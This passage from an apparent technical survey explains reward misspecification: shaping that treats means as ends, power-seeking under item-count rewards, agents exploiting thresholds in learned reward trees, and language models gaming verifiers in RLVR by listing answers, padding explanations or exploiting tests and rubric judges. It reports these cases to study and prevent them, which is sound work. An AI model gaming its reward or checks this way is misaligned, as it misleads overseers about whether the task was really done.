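Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state would be its value, the return the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of -1 and moves go as intended about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated this value by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 and negating the result.

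Rewarding an agent for a change in value is safe in theory, but rewarding it for being in a valuable state is dangerous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that even a little of the second kind of reward can cause misalignment. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A reward for eating vegetables suits only someone who likes them.

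Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which earns 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which earns −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M, and from which it returns to the common state.

To put numbers on this, let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal 5 points instead of −1, to encourage the agent along the way:

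| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the worst true reward available. Any bonus above 0.99 points would have been enough to cause this. Someone comparing the two numbers could easily think the bonus was modest, because the terminal goal still earns 20 times as much per visit.

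Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world, using proxies that give weight 1 − β to the true reward and β to the value of each state. For any β above zero, the policy that maximizes the proxy earns the minimum true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, the instrumental goal's value is almost as high as the terminal goal's and about 97 points higher than the common state's. A β of just over 2% is then enough to produce the failure.

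The explanation is the same as for the courier, where the optimum also sits at a corner. The possible shares of time the agent can spend in each state form a triangle, with one corner for each policy in the table. The triangle is very flat because no policy can visit the terminal goal often, so a slight change in the reward is enough to move the optimum from one corner to another. The courier's optimum jumps when the weights become equal, while in this world the jump happens very close to the true reward.

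An environment is vulnerable when it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and valuable states that earn little true reward themselves but that the agent can visit as often as it likes. Marklund and colleagues find both in a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. A reward learned from human feedback gave points for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist earns more by repeating the one-minute exercise than by moving on to longer ones. The reward that led to endless drinking in Booth and colleagues' grid world has the same structure, since drinking matters there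 only because it makes eating possible.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. Their argument also applies to learned rewards. People often choose between two situations according to what they expect to happen next, and a standard method for learning rewards from choices interprets those expectations as immediate reward. If people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward. A readable reward has an advantage here because someone can ask whether each of its terms is an end in itself.

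Shi and Knox's method begins with that question, but its later steps can put means back into the reward. To make measurement easier, the method may replace an outcome with its causes, and if the agent learns too slowly, the designer may add further causes as terms. The method doesn't require the designer to add these means as potentials.

Even potentials based on value can work poorly in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study of rewards based on how much worse each action is than the best one. The exact rewards preserve the optimal policy, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of tasks that end after a limited time.

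### Rewards that count items

Montezuma's Revenge illustrates another effect of weighted sums. The player can collect keys, swords, torches and amulets. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that gets a fixed number of points for each item it holds after 1,000 steps. They ask how often the best policy leaves the first room, which contains only a key.

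The argument works by swapping weights. In a simplified version, the agent can end with a key if it stays in the room, or with a sword, torch or amulet if it leaves. The four items have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If the key has the 4, the agent stays. Swapping the key's weight with the sword's makes the agent leave for the sword. The same swap works for the torch and the amulet, so each weighting that keeps the agent in the room corresponds to three that send it out. The agent stays under 6 of the 24 possible orders and leaves under the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the ratio is also at least three to one for the game's item counts, where the weights can be any real numbers.

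So under most weightings, the agent goes where it can reach more kinds of items, whichever item it then takes. Turner and Tadepalli treat this as a simple form of seeking power, by which they mean keeping many options open.

Their result doesn't depend on full maximization. It also holds for agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, agents that draw several outcomes at random and take the best, and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. It even holds for agents that choose the worst outcome. The tendency arises because there are more options outside the room than inside it. A quantilizer that starts from ordinary human behavior might behave differently, because people may rarely choose most of the options outside.

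Weak learners are an exception. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of weights could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will show the tendency more strongly because they can reach more outcomes. They also observe that a weighted sum of four item counts trains competent agents more easily than an arbitrary reward for every possible screen would, because the weighted sum follows regular patterns. In this respect, a simpler reward helps the agent reach more outcomes.

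"Most weightings" refers to a count of possible weightings, but designers choose weights deliberately. Someone who wants the agent to stay can give the key a positive weight and everything else a negative one. The count also depends on some symmetry between the features. Turner shows that a result about rewards for arbitrary outcomes carries over to a weighted sum if exchanging the outcomes amounts to exchanging features. The courier meets this condition because swapping speed and clearance leaves the set of possible settings unchanged. Exchanging the weights 2 and 1 moves the robot from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and equally many weightings favor each corner. If clearance could reach only 1, the exchange would fail because the robot could not get to (1, 3).

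### Finding the limit from the weights

The signs of the weights in a sum show which way the agent will push each feature, and their ratios show how much of one feature it will trade for another. Under 3v + 2c, the robot gives up a unit of clearance whenever doing so gains more than two thirds of a unit of speed. A reader can also expect the agent to keep pushing until something stops it, because each added unit of a feature changes the reward by the same amount.

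If the features don't compete, the reader can predict the outcome from the signs of the weights, because every feature with a positive weight goes to its maximum. If they do compete, the reader also has to know which trade-offs the environment allows, as with the limit in the courier's building.

The agent may also stop at a limit that the designer never thought of as one. The circling bicycle could keep collecting points until its run ended. Pan and colleagues' agent held a car at zero, the lowest possible speed, which nobody would guess from a positive weight on average velocity.

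Even a reader who finds the right corner learns only the feature values there, and these can be the same whether the courier carries its parcels or throws them.

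## What agents do at the thresholds of tree and rule rewards

A weighted sum gives an agent a reason to push a feature until something in the environment stops it. In a reward tree, every situation in a leaf earns the same reward, so the reward stops increasing with the feature at a threshold that anyone can read. This weakens the incentive to push features to extremes but makes the exact position of each threshold matter a great deal.

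### Flat leaves and steep edges

At a speed of 2, the courier robot's tree gives 0 points for a clearance of 0.99 and 2 points for a clearance of 1. The owner wants a clearance of 2, but the tree gives the robot no more points for that than for 1.

Where the robot ends up in the leaf depends on what else affects its total reward. If its clearance varies slightly from its target and nothing else matters, it does best to stay well away from the edge. At a speed of exactly 2, it would then choose a clearance of 2, the most the building allows. Anything that favors being near the edge, such as another term that rewards speed, changes this. Time can have the same effect, because an agent that earns points for every step it spends in a leaf gains by entering at the nearest edge and then has no reason to go further.

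### How close to the line?

The courier's short program can be used to work out how large a margin the robot should leave. It gives v points for a speed of v and subtracts a penalty if the clearance is below 1. In this example, clearance is in meters and the penalty is 11 points instead of 5. Indoors, speed and clearance can add up to at most 4, so each extra meter of clearance lowers the robot's top speed by one unit and loses it 1 point. A robot with perfect control would keep a clearance of exactly 1 meter.

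Now suppose the actual clearance varies around the target with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. If the robot aims for a margin of m meters beyond the line, its expected loss compared with perfect control is

m + 11 · Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(−m/σ) is the probability that the error carries it across the line. A slightly larger margin costs speed but lowers this probability. The two effects balance when

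(11/σ) · φ(m/σ) = 1

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Solving for m gives these margins:

| Standard deviation of the error | Best margin | Chance of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 104 cm | 1.9% |
| 10 cm | 27.5 cm | 0.3% |
| 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 0.02% |

A more precise robot crosses the line less often, but it also drives closer to the obstacles. Raising the penalty does little to prevent this. A penalty of 110 points would increase the 27.5 cm margin to 35 cm and the 3.5 cm margin to 4.1 cm. Moving the line outward by 10 cm would move every robot 10 cm farther from the obstacles.

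Greater precision does harm when the reward's threshold is slightly wrong. Suppose the safe distance is really 1.05 meters. The robot with a 10 cm error comes closer than that 1.2% of the time, while the robot with a 1 cm error does so 93% of the time. A designer who tested the reward on the less precise robot would probably conclude that the threshold was fine.

### Fitting leaves to people's preferences

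In a handwritten tree, someone has chosen each threshold. Bewley and Lecue instead find the thresholds from people's judgments about pairs of trajectories, in four steps:

1. Estimate a score for each whole trajectory. Trajectories that people prefer more often get higher scores.
2. Divide each score equally among the trajectory's timesteps. A leaf's reward is the average of these shares over all the timesteps that fall in it.
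3. Grow the tree. Try every available threshold on every measurement, and keep the one that makes the shares within each leaf most alike. Repeat this until the tree has 100 leaves.
4. Prune the tree by undoing the splits one at a time. Keep the size that best predicts the judgments, after a small charge for each leaf.

Step 2 is a guess about which moments earned a person's approval. Bewley and Lecue had no way to know, so they used equal shares, which assumed the least. They also tried fitting all the leaf rewards together by regression, but this gave extreme values to regions that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step.

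Dividing a trajectory's score equally among its steps makes the reward's boundaries imprecise. In an invented example, an agent in a maze has ten steps to reach food. In trajectory A, it spends four steps just short of the food and six on it, and scores 10 based on people's judgments. In trajectory B, it stays far away and scores 0. The data may or may not include trajectory C, in which the agent stops just short of the food and scores 2.

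| Region | Average share from A and B | Average share from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the food | 0 | 0 |
| Just short of the food | 1 | 0.43 |
| On the food | 1 | 1 |

If the data include only A and B, a threshold at the edge of the food doesn't help the tree, because the steps on either side have the same average. The threshold becomes useful once the data include an agent that stopped in the gap and was ranked lower by a person. Competent agents rarely stop there, so recordings of good and bad behavior can easily lack an example.

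### What the agents did

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 judgments for each tree, which take a person roughly an hour. In some experiments, a program made the judgments using the task's standard reward, which served as the true reward. In others, the judgments came from 62 survey respondents or from one of the researchers.

One task was a square maze, 10 units on a side, with food in a corner. When the program judged a fixed set of recordings, the leaf with the highest reward extended too far down, and some agents stopped just below the food. The error was larger with the survey judgments, where a high-reward leaf covered the upper third of the maze, so agents solved most of the maze and had no incentive to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suggest the same explanation as for the invented example, since most of the recorded agents that reached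 the upper third had gone on to the food.

In another task, an agent lands a small spacecraft. The first tree from the single judge gave a high reward for being close to the ground, regardless of vertical speed. The agent kept descending fast, and the true reward counted its landings as crashes. After the researchers stopped updating this tree, the agent kept scoring well on it while its true reward gradually fell. They saw the same pattern in the maze when one person gave the judgments.

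The third failure involved a simulated car that had to drive around four obstacles to a goal in a random position. The survey tree sensibly gave its highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Beyond that distance, it penalized the car for leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the vertical axis. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal.

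The corridor came from the car's starting position. The car always began in the middle of it, facing right, and goals to the right were easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead. The reward for facing away from the goal had a similar origin. Successful cars often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while failing cars drove straight at the goal and spent many steps stuck against one. With equal shares, each of those steps counted against facing the goal.

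The agent that Bewley and Lecue examined learned to avoid the penalties within about 50 episodes and then explored less. It sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move toward it. Two episodes from late in training were both in the top tenth by the tree's reward, but the car reached the goal in only one. In the other, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

### Judging later behavior

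To fix the problem in the maze and spacecraft tasks, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of judgments over more of the training. They collected judgments during the first 300 of 400 episodes in the maze and the first 190 of 200 for the spacecraft, instead of the first 100 in each. This gave the judge time to see the agent stop short or land hard, and to rank those attempts lower.

The new food leaf stayed inside the food, and the agent reliably entered it. The new spacecraft tree tested vertical speed, rewarding slow descent and giving a negative reward when the craft fell faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units. The agent slowed down as it approached the ground and landed softly. In both tasks, the agent earned nearly as much true reward as an agent trained directly on the true reward.

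Nobody wrote the −0.55 threshold by hand, but anyone can find it in the tree and ask whether landing at that speed is safe. The evidence for the repair is thin because it comes from one longer run per task, judged by a researcher.

Bewley and Lecue suggest balancing the recordings better when they are fixed in advance. For example, a driving dataset could include as many successful trips to the left as to the right. Their method also prioritizes judgments of trajectories whose scores are high or uncertain, which helps to catch those the tree overrates. This couldn't work in the survey, because they updated the tree only after all the answers had arrived.

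Even a good repair leaves some error. In a maze run where the program evaluated new behavior throughout the first 100 episodes, the best leaf began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, while the food began at 8 on both axes. The agent learned to reach the food quickly, and its occasional failures had another cause. But in a strip 0.05 units wide, it could still earn the full proxy reward without reaching the food, and the margin calculation suggests that a gap this small matters more as an agent's control improves.

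### An altitude limit

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) applied a revised version of the method to a simulated fighter jet. In one task, the agent chases another jet that flies an erratic path for 20 steps of about a second each. The true reward subtracts points for losing sight of the other jet, for banking, and for being nearer or further than an ideal distance of 20. It also subtracts 100 points for every step below an altitude of 50, but adds nothing for flying higher than that.

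A program used this reward to make 1,000 pairwise comparisons among 200 flights. The researchers also changed how the tree grows, choosing each new threshold to correct as many wrongly predicted comparisons as possible rather than to make the shares in each leaf alike. Their best tree for this task had 17 leaves and included the altitude limit.

The agent trained on it learned to fly just above the limit and broke the limit in 8 of 500 flights (1.6%). Trees grown by the older rule did not learn the limit precisely.

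This threshold was based on very few examples. Only four of the 200 flights had entered the low-altitude leaf, for 30 steps in total. But 49 comparisons paired one of those four with a flight that had visited the neighboring leaf and not the low-altitude one, and the program preferred the flight that stayed out every time.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, call the altitude limit the most safety-critical part of this task and count the agent's behavior as a success. They are right by the true reward, since agents trained on this tree scored slightly better on it than agents trained on the true reward directly. A pilot might want more height than the agent keeps, but then the experiment's true reward would be wrong, and so would any tree that matched it.

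The same tree divided distance much more coarsely. The ideal distance was 20, but the lowest threshold it tested was 43.3. Its distance tests therefore gave the agent no reason to come closer than that, though this evidently did little harm.

A tree can only approximate a steady slope with a series of steps, which may explain why, of the study's three tasks, agents trained with trees lost the most true reward in the one where that reward was a plain weighted sum. Their median loss there was 12%, measured as a share of the gap between training on the true reward and acting at random, while agents trained with neural networks had a median loss of zero. In the chase and in a landing task, where the true rewards included sudden jumps, the losses with trees were 4% and 5%. Bewley and colleagues think trees may come closer to networks as the true reward becomes less linear, but they want more experiments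 before concluding this.

The sign of a leaf's reward also mattered in the landing task. An agent collects this reward at every step, so positive leaves encourage it to prolong a run and negative ones encourage it to end the run. Comparisons between flights of equal length can't determine the sign, because adding the same amount to every leaf doesn't change how those flights rank. The researchers made every leaf negative for landing, since a run usually ended when the aircraft reached the runway.

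### Correct, misplaced and missing thresholds

The jet and the maze agents all did what a step-shaped reward encourages, but only some of them were exploiting it. Whether an agent was exploiting the reward depends on where the true reward changes.

| Threshold | Example | Effect on the true reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Jet just above an altitude of 50 | None, unless the jet slips below | Move the limit up if slips are too frequent |
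| Misplaced | Maze agent just short of the food | The agent gets no food | Move the edge of the leaf to the edge of the food |
| Missing | Spacecraft near the ground at high speed | The craft crashes | Add a test of vertical speed |

To check whether a threshold is correct, a reviewer can compare situations just on either side of it and ask whether the true reward changes there. How close an agent stays to the threshold doesn't show this. The true reward does change at the jet's threshold, but it didn't at the first food leaf's. The corridor in the car's tree would fail this check at any position, so the fix is to delete it.

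A reviewer can't inspect a missing threshold, or a missing term in a weighted sum, because neither is written down. The spacecraft crashed well inside a leaf, so to find the missing threshold, a reviewer would have to look within that leaf for two situations that a person would rank very differently, such as a fast descent and a slow one. Gaps in written regulations are hard to find for the same reason, whether a person or a language model is looking.

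### People who are paid or taxed by threshold

People also respond to rules with thresholds. A salesperson might get a bonus for selling 100 machines in a year and have sold 96 by December. Bringing four orders forward from January would earn the bonus, though the company would sell no more machines over the two years. A colleague with 60 sales would have no chance of the bonus and would do better to delay orders until January, when they count toward next year's bonus.

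Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of this in manufacturing firms' sales. Beyond the usual variation over the calendar year, firms sold more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning than in the middle. Prices also varied with the fiscal year. The evidence is indirect because it concerns whole firms' sales, but it fits the incentives in contracts that make pay a nonlinear function of revenue.

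Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's income tax from 2006 to 2008, using about a million tax returns a year. When a person's income crossed a cutoff, a higher rate applied to all of it, so the total tax jumped. Economists call such a jump a notch. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rate rises from 10% to 11% at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 450,000, but someone who earns one rupee more keeps about 445,000. A person has to earn about 505,600 to keep 450,000 again, so anyone who earns between 500,000 and 505,600 would keep more by earning exactly 500,000.

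Kleven and Waseem found a large, sharp cluster of self-employed people's incomes below every notch and unusually few above it. The pattern was weaker among wage earners. Another rule applied higher rates to anyone who got more than half their income from self-employment, and unusually many people reported a share just under half.

In the ranges where earning less would have left people with more, however, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed did not respond to the notch. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in these ranges. Kleven and Waseem estimate that if people faced no obstacles, such as inattention or difficulty changing their income, the clusters would be 10 times as large for wage earners and 2 to 5 times as large for the self-employed. If that is right, a designer who judged a threshold by how people behave around it would badly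 underestimate the response of a strong optimizer.

Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, studied small businesses in South Africa, where the tax rate on additional income rises at certain thresholds. They modeled each business as choosing from a scattered set of possible incomes, so it usually can't hit a threshold exactly. Businesses that paid a tax practitioner clustered more tightly around the thresholds than others did. This matches the robot whose margin shrinks as its control improves, although businesses that hire practitioners may differ in other ways.

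### Softening a threshold

Economists call the South African thresholds kinks. Crossing one changes the tax rate on further income but not the tax on income already earned, without the sudden loss that a notch causes.

A 2008 reform in Pakistan allows a comparison of notches and kinks. It gave wage earners an alternative tax schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. The clusters at the old notches disappeared, and any new clusters at the kinks were small and not statistically significant. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), the published version of the Pakistani study, concludes that notches cause large responses even among people who would respond only modestly to a gradual change in tax.

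But a kink doesn't move a precise agent away from the line. Suppose the courier loses 22 points for each meter by which its clearance falls short of 1 meter, so a clearance of 0.5 meters loses 11 points. Below the line, extra clearance reduces the penalty by 22 points per meter and loses 1 point per meter. Above the line, it only loses the 1 point per meter. A courier with perfect control therefore still keeps exactly 1 meter. A courier with normally distributed error does best when 22 · Φ(−m/σ) = 1, so it crosses the line 4.5% of the time however precise it is. It crosses more often than it did under the sudden penalty of 11 points, but most crossings are shallow and lose few points.

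To keep a precise robot at a distance, the penalty has to begin before the line. One way is to blur the sudden penalty, replacing it with

11 · Φ((1 − c)/0.1)

This costs 5.5 points at a clearance of 1 meter and almost nothing at 1.3 meters. Blurring has the same effect on the best margin as adding an independent 10 cm error to the robot's position:

| Standard deviation of the error | Margin with a sudden penalty | Margin with a blurred penalty |
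|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 27.5 cm | 37.1 cm |
| 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 27.6 cm |
| None | 0 cm | 27.5 cm |

The margin now depends mostly on the blur, which the designer chooses, and much less on the robot's skill. If the safe distance is really 1.05 meters, the precise robot almost never comes closer than that with the blurred penalty, whereas it did so 93% of the time with a sudden one. It is also slower by about a quarter of a unit of speed as a result. Kalra and Brown's differentiable trees have similarly blurred thresholds.

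Blurring a threshold only helps with errors smaller than the margin it creates. In the maze, blurring the edge of the leaf that covered the upper third would have moved agents slightly further in, but the reward would have stayed flat across most of the leaf, and the food would still have been some way off. The spacecraft's first tree had no threshold for speed, so there was nothing to blur.

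## Exploits of rewards written as code, tests and checklists

The spacecraft's first tree had no test of vertical speed. A program can have similar gaps, even though it can test almost anything its author can express in code, because it checks only the data it receives, such as a sensor reading or a piece of text. Something other than success can produce the same data.

Suppose the courier robot earns a point whenever a scanner at the recipient's door reads a parcel's label. The rule fits on one line and works as written, but it also gives a point for a loose label with no parcel attached, or for a parcel whose contents are broken. Software tests have the same weakness. A test of a sorting program might check only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

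A reward function's code shows which test it applies but doesn't list every output that would pass. An optimizer tries far more outputs than the few typical ones the programmer pictures.

### The boat and the brick

The racing boat that went in circles is the standard example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to a bonus that was not potential-based, the same fault that sent the simulated bicycle in circles.

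In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), researchers trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their reward included 0.25 for grasping the first brick, which counted as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. They wrote that this height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick", but one version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. With another version, the agent wouldn't stack the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

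*Specification gaming*, Google DeepMind's post retelling the case, says that the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face. A co-author later clarified that the reward was a fixed bonus for passing 3 cm. Placing the brick upside down on top of the other one would have earned the same bonus but taken more work. The post suggests two further conditions for a proper stack: the brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions seem so obvious that a designer might not write them down until an agent violates them.

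### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Developers now train language models on coded rewards at a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks each answer and the model trains on the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining different kinds of failure into one rate. A model might satisfy the visible test cases without solving the problem, tamper with the system that runs the tests, or neglect qualities that no test measures. The survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. It treats the comparison as only suggestive because the models come from a single family.

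Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an exploit that is harder to notice than tampering because it leaves the verifier unchanged. They gave models logic puzzles that each describe several trains and their cars, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to infer a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right labels. It doesn't compare the model's wording with a standard answer, because people can write the same rule in many equivalent ways.

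An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also gets every label right. Some models gave such a list openly. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named individual cars, so it applied to the right trains without describing anything they had in common.

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, leave their colors and other properties alone, and check the same answer again:

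| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| Train 0 is eastbound | Passes | Fails |

An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of complexity. All the models together took 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, so these sums say less about models in general than they seem to. GPT-5 mini gives a clearer picture of what extra computing does, because the researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort:

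| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts on all puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles really solved | Hardest 250 puzzles answered with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| High | 84 | 44% | 24% |

More reasoning produced more real solutions and more shortcuts. At high reasoning effort, about a third of the answers that passed the original check on the hardest puzzles were shortcuts. But the full GPT-5, a larger model than GPT-5 mini, solved more of these puzzles and took only four shortcuts in all. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the task better and resort to listing only when they can't find the rule.

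Models trained without RLVR took no shortcuts, but this comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to presume how companies had trained some of the models. Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on the original check and one on the renamed puzzles. The first copy's rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, its reward was about 3.5 points higher under the original check, out of a maximum of 10. The copy trained on renamed puzzles showed almost no gap throughout.

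The repair takes little work and is easy to read, but someone first had to notice that models were listing labels. Helff and colleagues tested only this kind of puzzle, and renaming objects may not expose shortcuts in other tasks.

### Seven ways to spoil a verifier

Researchers usually can't measure a verifier's error on each answer, because that would require a perfect verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that has one. The task uses access policies, which are programs that allow or block requests from AI agents. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

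The researchers could compute every correct explanation. A set of features is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if nothing can be dropped from it. Apart from deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall, R, is the share of such a set that the explanation covers. If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three along with five irrelevant ones, P is 3/8, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives this explanation the full score, because adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient.

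Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the exact reward and on verifiers with seven kinds of flaw. The model's true score began at 0.73. Two numbers in a row are from two separate runs:

| What the verifier does | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Gives the exact reward | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Measures recall and ignores precision | 0.69 |
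| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.64 |
| Confuses related features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.87 |

The sufficiency check produced the lowest score, nearly tied with the single run at 30% noise. The noisy verifier scored the trained model lower than it deserved, which might prompt a developer to investigate. The sufficiency check scored it too high, giving 0.94 in one run when the true score was 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and in the other run the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Its explanations did not get longer, so a developer watching for wordy answers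 would have missed the padding.

Checking only the decision word caused a different problem, because almost every answer contained the right word and earned the same reward. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The three verifiers in the last rows of the table sometimes gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and this training method mostly uses the ranking.

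Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was about 0.5 for the word check and 0.21 for the sufficiency check. If u is the share of training steps that give the model any signal, the loss in true reward roughly followed

loss ≈ β · s · u

The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the difference arises because scores that are too high give the model a wrong target, while scores that are too low mostly waste training. The formula is only a rough guide, even for the runs it was based on. For the word check, u was only 13/150, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.08, half the actual loss of 0.16.

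The original figures did not hold when the researchers repeated the work with different software and another model. The sufficiency check did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers could not explain why it was smaller. In a matched pair of repeat runs, the recall check did more harm than the sufficiency check.

The true reward in this study is also a formula, and it can also reward padding. On a set of real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest F1 of any version tested, because it cited nearly every relevant feature and this high recall outweighed its low precision.

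### Errors that many questions share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that the damage from a verifier's errors also depends on whether it accepts the same wrong answer to many questions. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate stayed the same. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

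Before training, about 13% of the answers that the verifier accepted were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes that less likely. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

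Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that training only preserves exploits a model already used, while others found that training makes exploits more common. Li and colleagues' own results also depended on the size of the training steps, so the number of problems that share an error can't be the whole explanation.

The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. According to its *Investigating reward hacking*, getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that when the Qwen 3 models it used learn to exploit the tests in one coding problem, they tend not to do the same in the next.

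### When the verifier misapplies a rubric

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often write a rubric and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on the criteria. It recommends rubrics partly because a person can see why an answer scored well.

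Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for listing two warning signs and 2 for recommending fluids. An answer that covers the doctor and the fluids but lists only one warning sign should get 7 points out of 10. If the verifier mistakenly credits the warning signs, the answer gets 10. An answer that meets all three criteria but adds a false medical claim also gets 10, even though the verifier has applied the rubric correctly, because the rubric has no criterion about false claims.

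Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two faults separately. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). To find the verifier's errors, they had three more capable models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected:

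| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the credits the weak verifier gave late in training were therefore wrong. The real shares of wrong credits are probably higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three judges rejected it. Repeating the medical experiment with models two and four times as large gave the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

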